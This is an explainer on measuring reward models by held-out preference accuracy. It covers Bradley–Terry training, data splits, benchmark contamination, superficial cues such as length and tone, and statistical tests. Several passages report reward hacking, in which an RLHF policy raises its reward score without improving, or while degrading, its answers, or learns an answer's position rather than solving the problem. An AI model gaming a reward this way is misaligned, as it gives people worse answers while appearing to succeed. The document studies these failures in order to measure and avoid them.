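# Evaluating reward models by held-out preference accuracy, and the superficial cues it can miss

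## What a reward model is and what a preference test asks of it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, used as a proxy for the response's quality. Developers use reward models to train language models because they need far more judgements of quality than people can supply. To build a reward model, they collect comparisons in which a person or another model looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then adjust the reward model until its scores agree with the marks. To check the result, developers usually set aside some of the comparisons, called held-out pairs, and measure the reward model's preference accuracy, which is the share of those pairs in which it scores the marked response higher.

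Held-out preference accuracy is a sensible test with a known weakness. A reward model can score well by relying on length, formatting or a friendly tone, as long as those features tend to accompany the response labeled as preferred.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, that the labels can come from human annotators, language models acting as judges, or automatic signals such as a known right answer. In an invented example, someone asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?", and a language model produces three responses.

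| Response | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in portions, and reheat it until it steams all the way through. | 20 |
| B | Yes, cooked rice freezes well. | 5 |
| C | Great question! Rice is a wonderful staple that many people enjoy, and it is natural to wonder about storing it. The good news is that yes, cooked rice can certainly go in the freezer! | 34 |

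An annotator who wants to eat the rice safely picks A over B and A over C, which makes two preference pairs. A is the longer response in the first pair and the shorter one in the second.

The usual way of turning such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and first served to rank competitors from the results of their matches. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

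P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If a reward model scores A at 2.1 and B at 0.7, the difference is 1.4 and the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is about 0.80. The margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score.

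Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this quantity, averaged over the training pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A margin of 1.4 gives a loss of 0.22. If the same reward model gives C, with its cheerful padding, a score of 2.6, the margin in the pair A–C is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97. A pair's effect on the scores during training is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which is close to 1 when the rejected response scores far higher, one half at a tie, and almost 0 when the chosen response is far ahead.

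The standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

Bradley and Terry had in mind competitors who meet often. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that preference data differ from this. On a public arena where users compare chatbots, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each on average, which is enough to estimate each model's score from its own record. In a typical preference dataset, a given response appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from features of the text. The loss does not restrict which features these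 are, so they could include word count as well as factual accuracy.

Every term in the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the predicted probabilities therefore stay the same if any quantity c that depends on the prompt alone is added to the score of every response to that prompt. The margin becomes (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c), and the c cancels. So the 2.1 for response A has no meaning by itself. It doesn't show that A is a good answer, or that A is better than a sonnet that scored 1.3 under another prompt, because training never fixed where zero lies for either prompt. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether its predicted probabilities match how often annotators agree) and what happens when someone uses it, rather than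 by its raw scores.

### Best-of-N and RLHF

Best-of-N sampling is the simpler of the two main uses. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Only the order of the scores within one prompt matters, so the choice of zero point does not affect the result, and neither does any rescaling that preserves the order. With the scores above, best-of-3 over the rice answers returns C. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring responses, which is called rejection sampling. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

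Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This repeats over thousands of batches or more. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that policies trained without some restraint often end up writing nonsense. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without improving the response, or while making it worse.

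The standard restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, and β sets the price of moving. Most RLHF implementations still use this penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores.

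Zhao derives the ideal solution to this problem. The trained policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting policy could write only A, B and C, each equally often. The trained policy would write C about 57 per cent of the time with β = 1, and about 88 per cent of the time with β = 0.25. A weaker penalty therefore amplifies the reward model's errors. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly. That is exactly true for best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it is harder to reconcile with this formula, which also depends on the sizes of the margins between them.

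### Learned rewards and automatic checks in 2026

Some tasks don't need a learned score. A short program can extract the final answer to a maths problem and compare it with the known result, and unit tests can check whether code works. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and Lambert describes how it became the main way to train reasoning models after OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Most of these set-ups use no learned reward model. Many also drop the drift penalty, since a correctness check is much harder to game.

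Developers still use learned reward models where no such check exists, such as for chat, writing, advice, and the tone and completeness of an explanation. A single training run often uses both checks and a learned reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a learned reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. That reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and its developers trained it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above.

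*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) measured how much a learned reward model contributes by varying the prompts and the reward separately. On maths prompts, replacing the checker with a reward model lowered code scores by a few points but otherwise changed little. The prompts mattered more for open-ended quality, measured by a chat benchmark that corrects for length. With a reward model, the score rose from 34.3 when all the training prompts were maths problems to 61.2 when they were all chat requests, but with a checker it stayed low whatever the prompts.

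There are alternatives to trained reward models for open-ended tasks. Direct preference optimisation fits the policy to the preference pairs without training a separate reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also does without one, replacing the learned score with a written rubric for each prompt, executable checks for hard constraints, and an overall quality score. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. Held-out preference pairs can be used to test any method that ranks responses, and Malik and colleagues tested both prompted judges and trained reward models on theirs.

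### Why held-out accuracy became the usual test

Reward models are learned because nobody can write down the true reward function for a good answer, which also means they can't be checked against that function directly. Casper and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to train a policy against the reward model and then evaluate what the policy writes. They call this process "inherently expensive and noisy". The outcome also depends on the learning algorithm, the policy's architecture, the computing budget and several smaller settings, so a bad result may come from the reward model or from any of these.

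Lambert gives figures for how much computing power reinforcement learning can take. After the open model Olmo 3 Think 32B was released, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 113,000 GPU-hours. That run used verifiable rewards, but a run of the same length against a reward model would also require substantial computing. This was only one run, and developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the final few runs.

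Scoring a held-out pair takes two passes through the reward model and no training. Lambert suggests that even 50 to 200 examples make a useful small test, quick enough to repeat while adjusting training settings. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, which most groups could not have done if each model had required its own RLHF run.

Besides its low cost, the test has the advantage of using the one thing that Bradley–Terry training determines, the comparison of two responses to the same prompt, and ignoring the arbitrary zero of the reward scale. It also ignores the size of the margin, so a chosen response that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 10.

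### Two things called memorising

People call two different failures memorising, and keeping the test pairs out of training protects against only one of them.

A large reward model can fit its training data by memorising particular pairs. It can store the fact that A beat B for a prompt about rice without learning anything that applies to a question about soup. Zhao gives the example of addition modulo 5, where the count returns to zero on reaching five. A network trained on 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2 can fit all three perfectly by storing them in a lookup table, but it can only work out that 2 + 4 = 1 if it has learned the operation. Held-out pairs reveal this kind of memorising because a reward model that relies on it gets only about half of them right, the same as a coin toss. According to Lambert, most developers train reward models for a single pass over the data because they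 worry about memorising, though Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help.

A reward model can also learn a shortcut, a rule that relies on a surface feature in place of the quality the annotators set out to judge. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 70 per cent of the training pairs. The rule "the longer answer wins" then gets those pairs right, along with about 70 per cent of held-out pairs from the same source, because the annotators' habit affects both sets. This differs from memorising because the rule carries over to new pairs. More data of the same kind may not remove the shortcut. Casper and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with unlimited and correctly labelled data, and that a reward model may learn one that uses incidental features.

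A superficial cue is a surface feature, such as length, formatting or tone, that correlates with the preference label without making the response better. That last condition is hard to apply because the same feature can be superficial in one pair of responses and a real improvement in another. Lambert observes that average users often prefer longer, complete answers to terse ones. His example is Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model that climbed ten places on a public leaderboard of human votes while its answers grew longer, which he thinks benefited the raters. But so many models had raised their scores on automatic chat benchmarks by writing more that the maintainers of at least two, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for length.

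In the rice example, the preference label records that the annotator preferred A to B, but not how much of that preference came from the advice on cooling and reheating and how much from A looking fuller. A is longer than B because it contains that advice, while C is longer than A because of the compliment and the filler. A reward model that favours length therefore gets the first pair right and the second wrong, and one that penalises length does the reverse.

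## Choosing the held-out pairs

The preference accuracy of a reward model that favours length depends on how many test pairs resemble the rice pair A–B and how many resemble A–C. Whoever assembles the test set sets this mix, often without noticing, when they divide the data, remove duplicates, and choose which models write the responses and who labels them.

### Splitting by prompt

One prompt often yields many pairs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. If a developer shuffles all the pairs and sets a tenth aside, pairs from the same ranking end up in both training and test. Suppose an annotator ranked three responses A, then B, then C, and the pairs A–B and B–C went into training while A–C was held out. A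 reward model that has memorised the two training pairs scores A above B and B above C, so it must also score A above C. It gets the held-out pair right without having learned anything that applies to another prompt. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

Ouyang and colleagues also removed duplicate prompts and split the data by user, so the validation and test sets contained no data from users in the training set. Most of their prompts came from users of a commercial service. An application built on such a service may send the same instruction many times with a different document attached, and a split by prompt would treat each of these as a new prompt.

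Developers who use a held-out set to make decisions need a second one. If they compare 50 training runs on the same pairs and keep the one with the highest accuracy, their choice partly reflects chance. The usual remedy is to make such choices on a validation set and score the final model on a separate test set.

### Near-duplicates and contamination

Two prompts can differ by a word and still be the same question. Lambert describes the standard check, which is to search both sets for shared runs of words (n-grams) or shared strings of, say, 50 characters. The same search is necessary when the test pairs come from a public benchmark, because benchmark prompts often end up in training data. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, shares prompts with the TruthfulQA benchmark. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training chat models, warns that collections of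 real chatbot conversations are especially likely to overlap with benchmarks.

The best-documented case of contamination among reward models involves the first RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 prompts. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs, and the larger one topped the RewardBench leaderboard. Lambert then searched their training prompts for runs of seven or more words that also occurred in RewardBench prompts, and published the results as natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The search matched 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark, and 530 of those were maths or coding prompts. Liu and colleagues also report matches for two other popular training sets, 800 for Preference 700K and 381 for Nectar.

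The copying seems to have been accidental. Many of the Skywork pairs came from Magpie, a method in which a language model receives an empty chat template and generates a user's request. Lambert suspects that the model used here, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on some of the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them.

Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the worst-affected part of their data and retrained. The average RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller reward model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger, whereas removing contamination should have lowered it. They guess that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences, though a change of half a point could also be chance. The cleaned data still matched 460 benchmark prompts, but removing those as well barely changed the scores. The search had compared only prompts, and a model can't learn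 which test response is the chosen one from seeing the same prompt with different responses, so training on the benchmark's own responses and labels would be more serious.

Word matching also misses paraphrases and multiple-choice questions whose options have been shuffled, as Zhilin Wang (2025) points out in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. Wang was suspicious of the leading model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which scored far above its rivals and whose developers had not released its training data. One part of the JudgeBench benchmark has 154 questions that end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which response is correct. The model's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 66.9 per cent, a loss of about 21 questions, while four related models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. Wang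 takes this as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark's template, but not as proof that the benchmark was in the training data.

### Which models write the responses

A reward model in use scores the responses of one particular policy, and its accuracy on other models' responses may not carry over. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, describes an experiment where accuracy fell from 72.3 to 70.3 per cent when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, but to 65.7 per cent when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Random words only crudely imitate another model's style, but the survey also reports drops of up to 7 per cent when implicit reward models scored another policy's responses. These models compute the score from a language model's own probabilities, as direct preference optimisation does.

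Reward models also slightly favor responses from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' responses to 977 prompts. Those built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true for Qwen and Tulu. A test set written mostly by one family of models could therefore give an advantage to reward models built on that family. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 models for this reason, and *RMB*, a benchmark from Fudan NLP Lab, uses 14.

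When pairs combine responses from two models and the chosen response usually comes from the stronger one, a reward model can pick it by recognising that model's style. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, avoid this in one half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They sample 32 responses to a prompt from a single model and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. They generally drop prompts that the model got right less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time, since a rare success may be a lucky guess.

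This method also produces natural errors, whereas many test sets contain planted ones, made by telling a model to get something wrong. Frick and colleagues object that planting errors biases what they look like. Malik and colleagues found support for this objection when they built the factuality questions for RewardBench 2, because natural errors were harder for reward models to catch than planted ones. They kept both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few questions.

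### Who or what labels the pairs

Human labels record the preferences that many developers want to predict, but people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training annotators agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and that a second group agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time. They cite 73 per cent agreement among researchers judging summaries in an earlier project. Agreement is lower for matters of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0 per cent of the time.

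People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use stored memories, ten participants repeated their judgements after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where they had first called one response only slightly better.

With this much disagreement, a reward model cannot match every individual human label. The highest achievable accuracy can still exceed the agreement rate, because a reward model can learn the majority's preference even when single annotators depart from it. The language model that judged the persuasive arguments matched the human majority 72.0 per cent of the time. Some developers raise the limit by keeping only pairs with a clear preference, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did for its tests. This makes the labels more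 reliable but removes the close calls, which are common when a reward model chooses among several responses from one policy.

Crowd votes are another source of human labels. The other half of Preference Proxy Evaluations consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous models. Frick and colleagues can collect new votes at any time, which is a good defence against contamination, but the votes also reflect whatever weight voters give to length and formatting.

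Labels from a language model or another reward model cost much less. About 59,500 of the 82,000 pairs in the Skywork data have labels from a reward model called ArmoRM, which scored five responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Accuracy on random held-out pairs from this data would mostly measure agreement with ArmoRM, including its mistakes. ArmoRM often gave higher scores to responses from a small Llama model than to those from much larger models, which suggested mistakes, so Liu and colleagues lowered the small model's scores by hand before selecting pairs.

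When a task has a checkable answer, a program can supply the label. Frick and colleagues use maths problems, multiple-choice questions, coding tasks with unit tests, and instructions that a script can verify. They describe the signal as unbiased by style. The check itself does ignore how a response is written, but wrong answers may still tend to be longer or messier than right ones, and then a reward model could use length as a cue here too. Malik and colleagues object that the prompts come from well-known benchmarks that developers also use to evaluate the trained policy.

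### What a random split can and cannot detect

When pairs are split at random by prompt, a reward model that has memorised its training pairs will be less accurate on the held-out ones. The usual precaution against memorising is to stop training after one epoch, or pass over the data. Malik and colleagues tested this by training 120 reward models for one, two or, in early runs, three epochs. They selected the best model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. The effect of extra epochs depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. In one set-up, the average score on RewardBench 2 was 60.0 after one epoch, 63.5 after two and 61.9 after three. With a learning rate about seven times higher, it fell from 55.6 to 52.9 and then to 49.8. It therefore seems better to choose the number of epochs by validation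 accuracy than to always stop after one.

A shortcut causes no such drop, because a random split leaves the cue about equally common in the training and test pairs. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example from question-answering language models rather than reward models. The experimenters trained models on maths problems rewritten as multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always A. Always choosing A earns full marks in training, and would do so on any held-out questions built the same way. Only a test with the correct answer in random positions could separate the models that solved the problems from those that had learned the position.

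The clearest evidence on reward models comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues' *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They compared standard reward models, which they call explicit, with implicit ones. Both kinds started from the same six language models and used the same data and loss. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
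|---|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH (maths) | Held out from the same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Held out from the same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | The same pairs, with responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

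The two kinds of reward model look equally good in the first row. On maths pairs from another source, the implicit models were close to guessing, while the other kind was nearly perfect. Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit models' greater reliance on the particular words in a response.

In a smaller experiment, the same researchers wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds scored 100 per cent on new prompts with the same eight responses. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100 per cent, but the implicit ones scored about 2 per cent, far below chance. Splitting the data by prompt had not revealed this weakness because the training and test sets contained the same responses.

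There are several other ways to divide the data, and they test for different things:

- A split by source uses test pairs that other people collected in another way. *GRAM* (2025), for instance, gives results on 1,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback dataset and, separately, on about 3,000 from RewardBench.
- A split by time uses pairs that did not exist when the model was trained. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) started from models released in January 2025, so it left out RewardBench and JudgeBench, which were older, and kept RewardBench 2, which came out that June.
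- A split by topic shows whether a reward model trained on chat can judge code. The implicit models did better than the explicit ones here, so a model that copes badly with new wording may still cope well with a new subject.
- A split by generating model keeps all of one model's responses out of training, which is the closest match to scoring a new policy.

The source of the held-out pairs can change which of two reward models scores higher. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares reward models trained on different public datasets. On the Chatbot Arena votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations, the model trained on 100,000 Arena votes scored 69.4, and one trained on the Infinity-Preference dataset scored 62.8. On RewardBench, the Arena-trained model scored 74.5 and the other scored 88.1.

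Held-out pairs from a new source may still not reveal a shortcut. A model that always picks the longer answer loses accuracy only if length predicts the preferred answer less reliably in the new pairs. If accuracy does fall, the drop alone doesn't identify the cause, because the topic, wording, annotators and generating models may all have changed at once.

### Building RewardBench 2

To build RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues began with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. About 70 per cent are previously unreleased requests that people had typed to chatbots. The team also made sure that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common evaluations of language models. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy.

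| Domain | Prompts | What the correct response does | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models, which must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the right answer | A majority vote of sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that it should decline | A language model with a rubric, then a manual check |
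| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The wrong responses answer an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | Manual writing and checking |

For precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a well-written response that broke the prompt's constraint might be better than a poor one that obeyed it.

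The first RewardBench took its prompts from existing evaluations, and the leading models had come close to its maximum score. Scores on the new benchmark are about 20 points lower on average. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They read this as possible "metric capture", meaning that developers had tuned their models to the first version. The evidence is suggestive but weak, since the team's own models shared two sources of training data and might have behaved more uniformly for that reason. Liu and colleagues had a similar doubt about their own work. Further filtering of their data raised their larger model's RewardBench score to 96.8, but they wrote that they could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or a better reward signal.

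New prompts do not guarantee pairs without cues. *UNMASK* (2026) automatically searched RewardBench 2 for surface features and found some that predicted the labels. Length and formatting tended to mark the rejected responses in Focus, and markdown headers helped predict the label in Factuality. In Safety, an apologetic refusal identified the chosen response with a precision of 1.00. This is unsurprising, because that domain is designed so that the correct response always declines and the three wrong ones comply. A reward model that gave every refusal a high score could do very well on it. The first RewardBench also had pairs in which refusing was the wrong answer, which such a model would fail.

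## Computing the accuracy and its uncertainty

For n held-out pairs, preference accuracy is

accuracy = (number of pairs in which r(chosen) > r(rejected)) / n.

The formula doesn't specify how to handle tied scores, how to combine different kinds of prompt, or how much to trust the result. These choices can change a score by more than the difference between two competing reward models.

### Tied scores

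Trained reward models rarely give two responses the same score, although rounding can cause ties. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, scores between 8 and 16 come in steps of 1/16. Language models asked to mark each response out of ten give ties much more often. Suppose such a model gives the chosen response the higher mark in 64 per cent of pairs, the lower mark in 16 per cent and the same mark in 20 per cent. Its accuracy is 64 per cent if ties count as errors, 74 per cent if each earns half a point, and 80 per cent if the developer drops them.

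Half a point for a tie is the easiest rule to defend, since breaking ties with a coin flip would earn the same on average. Dropping ties lets a judge skip the hard pairs. Papers score ties differently even on the same benchmark. On RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues give a judge half a point for a two-way tie at the top, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) and *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, use the same benchmark but count every tie as an error.

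Some judges read both responses together and name a winner, and their choice can depend on which response comes first. *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts differ. Human voters can also choose "tie", and Frick and colleagues leave out those votes.

A simple way to check the code is to run it on a fake reward model that scores every response zero. The accuracy should be 50 per cent if ties count as half a point and 0 if they count as errors. If it is 100 per cent, the code compares scores with ≥ instead of >.

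### Averaging over pairs or over domains

Most test sets cover several domains of different sizes. Averaging over all the pairs gives large domains more weight, while averaging the domain scores gives each domain the same weight. RewardBench 2 averages the domain scores, so each of its 160 prompts on precise instruction following counts about three times as much as each of its 495 Focus prompts.

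Whether domains are weighted equally or by their number of prompts can reverse a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, has an equally weighted average of 79.5 across the published domain scores, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has 78.4. When the domains are weighted by number of prompts, Gemini scores 80.4 and the Skywork model 84.4, because the Skywork model does best in the large Safety and Focus domains. Neither average is more correct in general. A developer who knows what the policy's users will ask could weight the domains to match.

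According to its leaderboard page on Hugging Face, the first RewardBench averaged accuracy over prompts within each section, then over sections. It also weighted 447 maths pairs to count as much as 984 coding pairs, and gave half weight to a group of older test sets whose training portions developers could have used.

### One correct response out of four

Outside the Ties domain, a reward model earns the point for a RewardBench 2 prompt only if it scores the correct response above all three wrong ones, so chance is 25 per cent rather than the 50 per cent of a pairwise comparison. The stricter rule also lowers the scores of models that perform well above chance. If a model ranks the correct response higher in 90 per cent of single comparisons, and the comparisons are independent, it will rank that response above all three wrong ones only 73 per cent of the time. The real figure is usually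 higher, because a correct response that scores above one wrong response is more likely to score above the others.

The Ties domain has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score has an accuracy part and a margin part. A reward model passes the accuracy part if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin part if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a model gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.1. It passes both parts, since the gap from green to brown is 1.5 and the spread from red to green is 0.4. If green scored 1.3, the model would still pass on accuracy but fail on margin.

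Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models can give very different scores to equally good answers, a serious fault that ordinary accuracy does not detect. When a Skywork reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, it gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles that year. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win a title, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. The paper therefore reports two numbers. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs in which the better response scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance, and specificity is the share of equally good pairs whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model had a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent and a specificity of 25 per cent.

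They also prove that a reward model can have perfect accuracy and still have this fault. Suppose quality comes in whole steps and the reward model's error on each response is spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step. A worse response then never outscores a better one. With a tolerance of ε steps, discriminative ability for responses one step apart is 1 − ε²/2, and specificity is ε(2 − ε). These are 100 and 0 per cent with no tolerance, and 87.5 and 75 per cent with a tolerance of half a step.

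### Confidence intervals and paired tests

The held-out pairs are a sample of the pairs that a developer could have collected, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error measures this variation. For an accuracy p on n independent pairs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.96 standard errors either side. At 72 per cent on 2,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.0 point and the interval runs from 70 to 74. With 200 pairs it runs from about 66 to 78.

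Weighting every domain equally usually gives a wider interval than weighting every prompt equally, because the smallest domains are the noisiest. The top reward model in Malik and colleagues' results scored 66.3 on precise instruction following, with a standard error of 3.7 points. The model's average across the five domains scored by simple accuracy has a standard error of about 1.0 point if domains are weighted equally and 0.7 if prompts are weighted equally.

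Two reward models tested on the same pairs need a different calculation. Suppose models A and B have these results on 2,000 pairs:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,330 | 130 |
| A wrong | 90 | 450 |

Reward model A scores 73 per cent and reward model B scores 71. If each had its own independent sample of 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.0² + 1.0²), or about 1.4 points. The 2-point gap would then be about 1.4 standard errors. If the models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in six.

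But they faced the same pairs, and on 1,780 of them both were right or both were wrong. Those pairs say nothing about which model is better. If A and B were equally good, each of the other 220 pairs would be equally likely to favour either, like a coin toss. The expected count for A would be 110, with a standard deviation of √220/2, or 7.4. A's 130 is 20 above that, so

z = (130 − 90)/√(130 + 90) = 2.7.

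By McNemar's test, two equally accurate reward models would show a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time. The standard error of the gap, computed from the paired differences, is 0.74 points, so the interval for A's lead runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

The saving depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate, and here the correlation is about 0.73. Readers can't work out the correlation from published accuracies alone, so Miller recommends that reports also give the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation.

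Comparing many models makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. Ten reward models make 45 comparisons, and even if all ten were equally good, about two of these would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can correct for this with Holm's method, which first requires the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05/45, or about 0.001. A's lead over B has a p-value of 0.007, which would not meet this threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one statistical model to all the results, and the paired test for two models is a special case of it.

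### Several pairs from one prompt

These standard errors assume that the pairs are drawn independently, but often they aren't. For the half of their benchmark with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues draw five pairs from the 32 responses to each prompt. The same response can appear in more than one pair, and a reward model that handles a prompt badly may get all five pairs wrong. The first RewardBench's 984 coding pairs come from only 164 problems, each in six programming languages.

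Clustered standard errors allow for this by including the correlation between results from the same prompt. If every prompt has m pairs and any two of its results have correlation c, the clustered standard error is about √(1 + (m − 1)c) times the ordinary one. If the 2,000 pairs above came from 400 prompts, with five pairs each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 1.48, and the pairs would carry about as much information as 900 independent ones. If the differences between A and B were correlated to the same degree, z would fall from 2.7 to 1.8, and A's lead would no longer be clear.

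On three question-answering tests, Miller found that clustered standard errors were between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large as the ordinary ones. The bootstrap is an alternative that recomputes the accuracy on many random resamples of the data and measures how much it varies. Each resample has to draw whole prompts with all their pairs, as *evalci* does. When many prompts share a template or come from the same user, it's safer to treat the template or user as the cluster. Understated errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

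### Wrong labels

More pairs shrink the standard error but do nothing about wrong labels. Let a be the reward model's true accuracy, measured against the response that really is better, and let e be the share of labels that point to the wrong response. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent,

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

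If a reward model's true accuracy is 90 per cent and 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.02, or 74 per cent. A perfect reward model would score 80 per cent.

By the same formula, noise multiplies every accuracy's distance from 50 per cent by 1 − 2e, which is 0.6 here. Two reward models with true accuracies of 90 and 85 per cent would have observed accuracies of 74 and 71 per cent, so it takes more pairs to tell them apart. If e is known, the true accuracy is a = (observed − e)/(1 − 2e), so an observed 72 per cent corresponds to a true accuracy of about 87 per cent.

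Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of their error rate e. Two annotators who err independently at rate e agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so the 73 per cent agreement among the InstructGPT annotators would imply an error rate of about 16 per cent. This assumes that one response in every pair is better and that the annotators' errors are independent.

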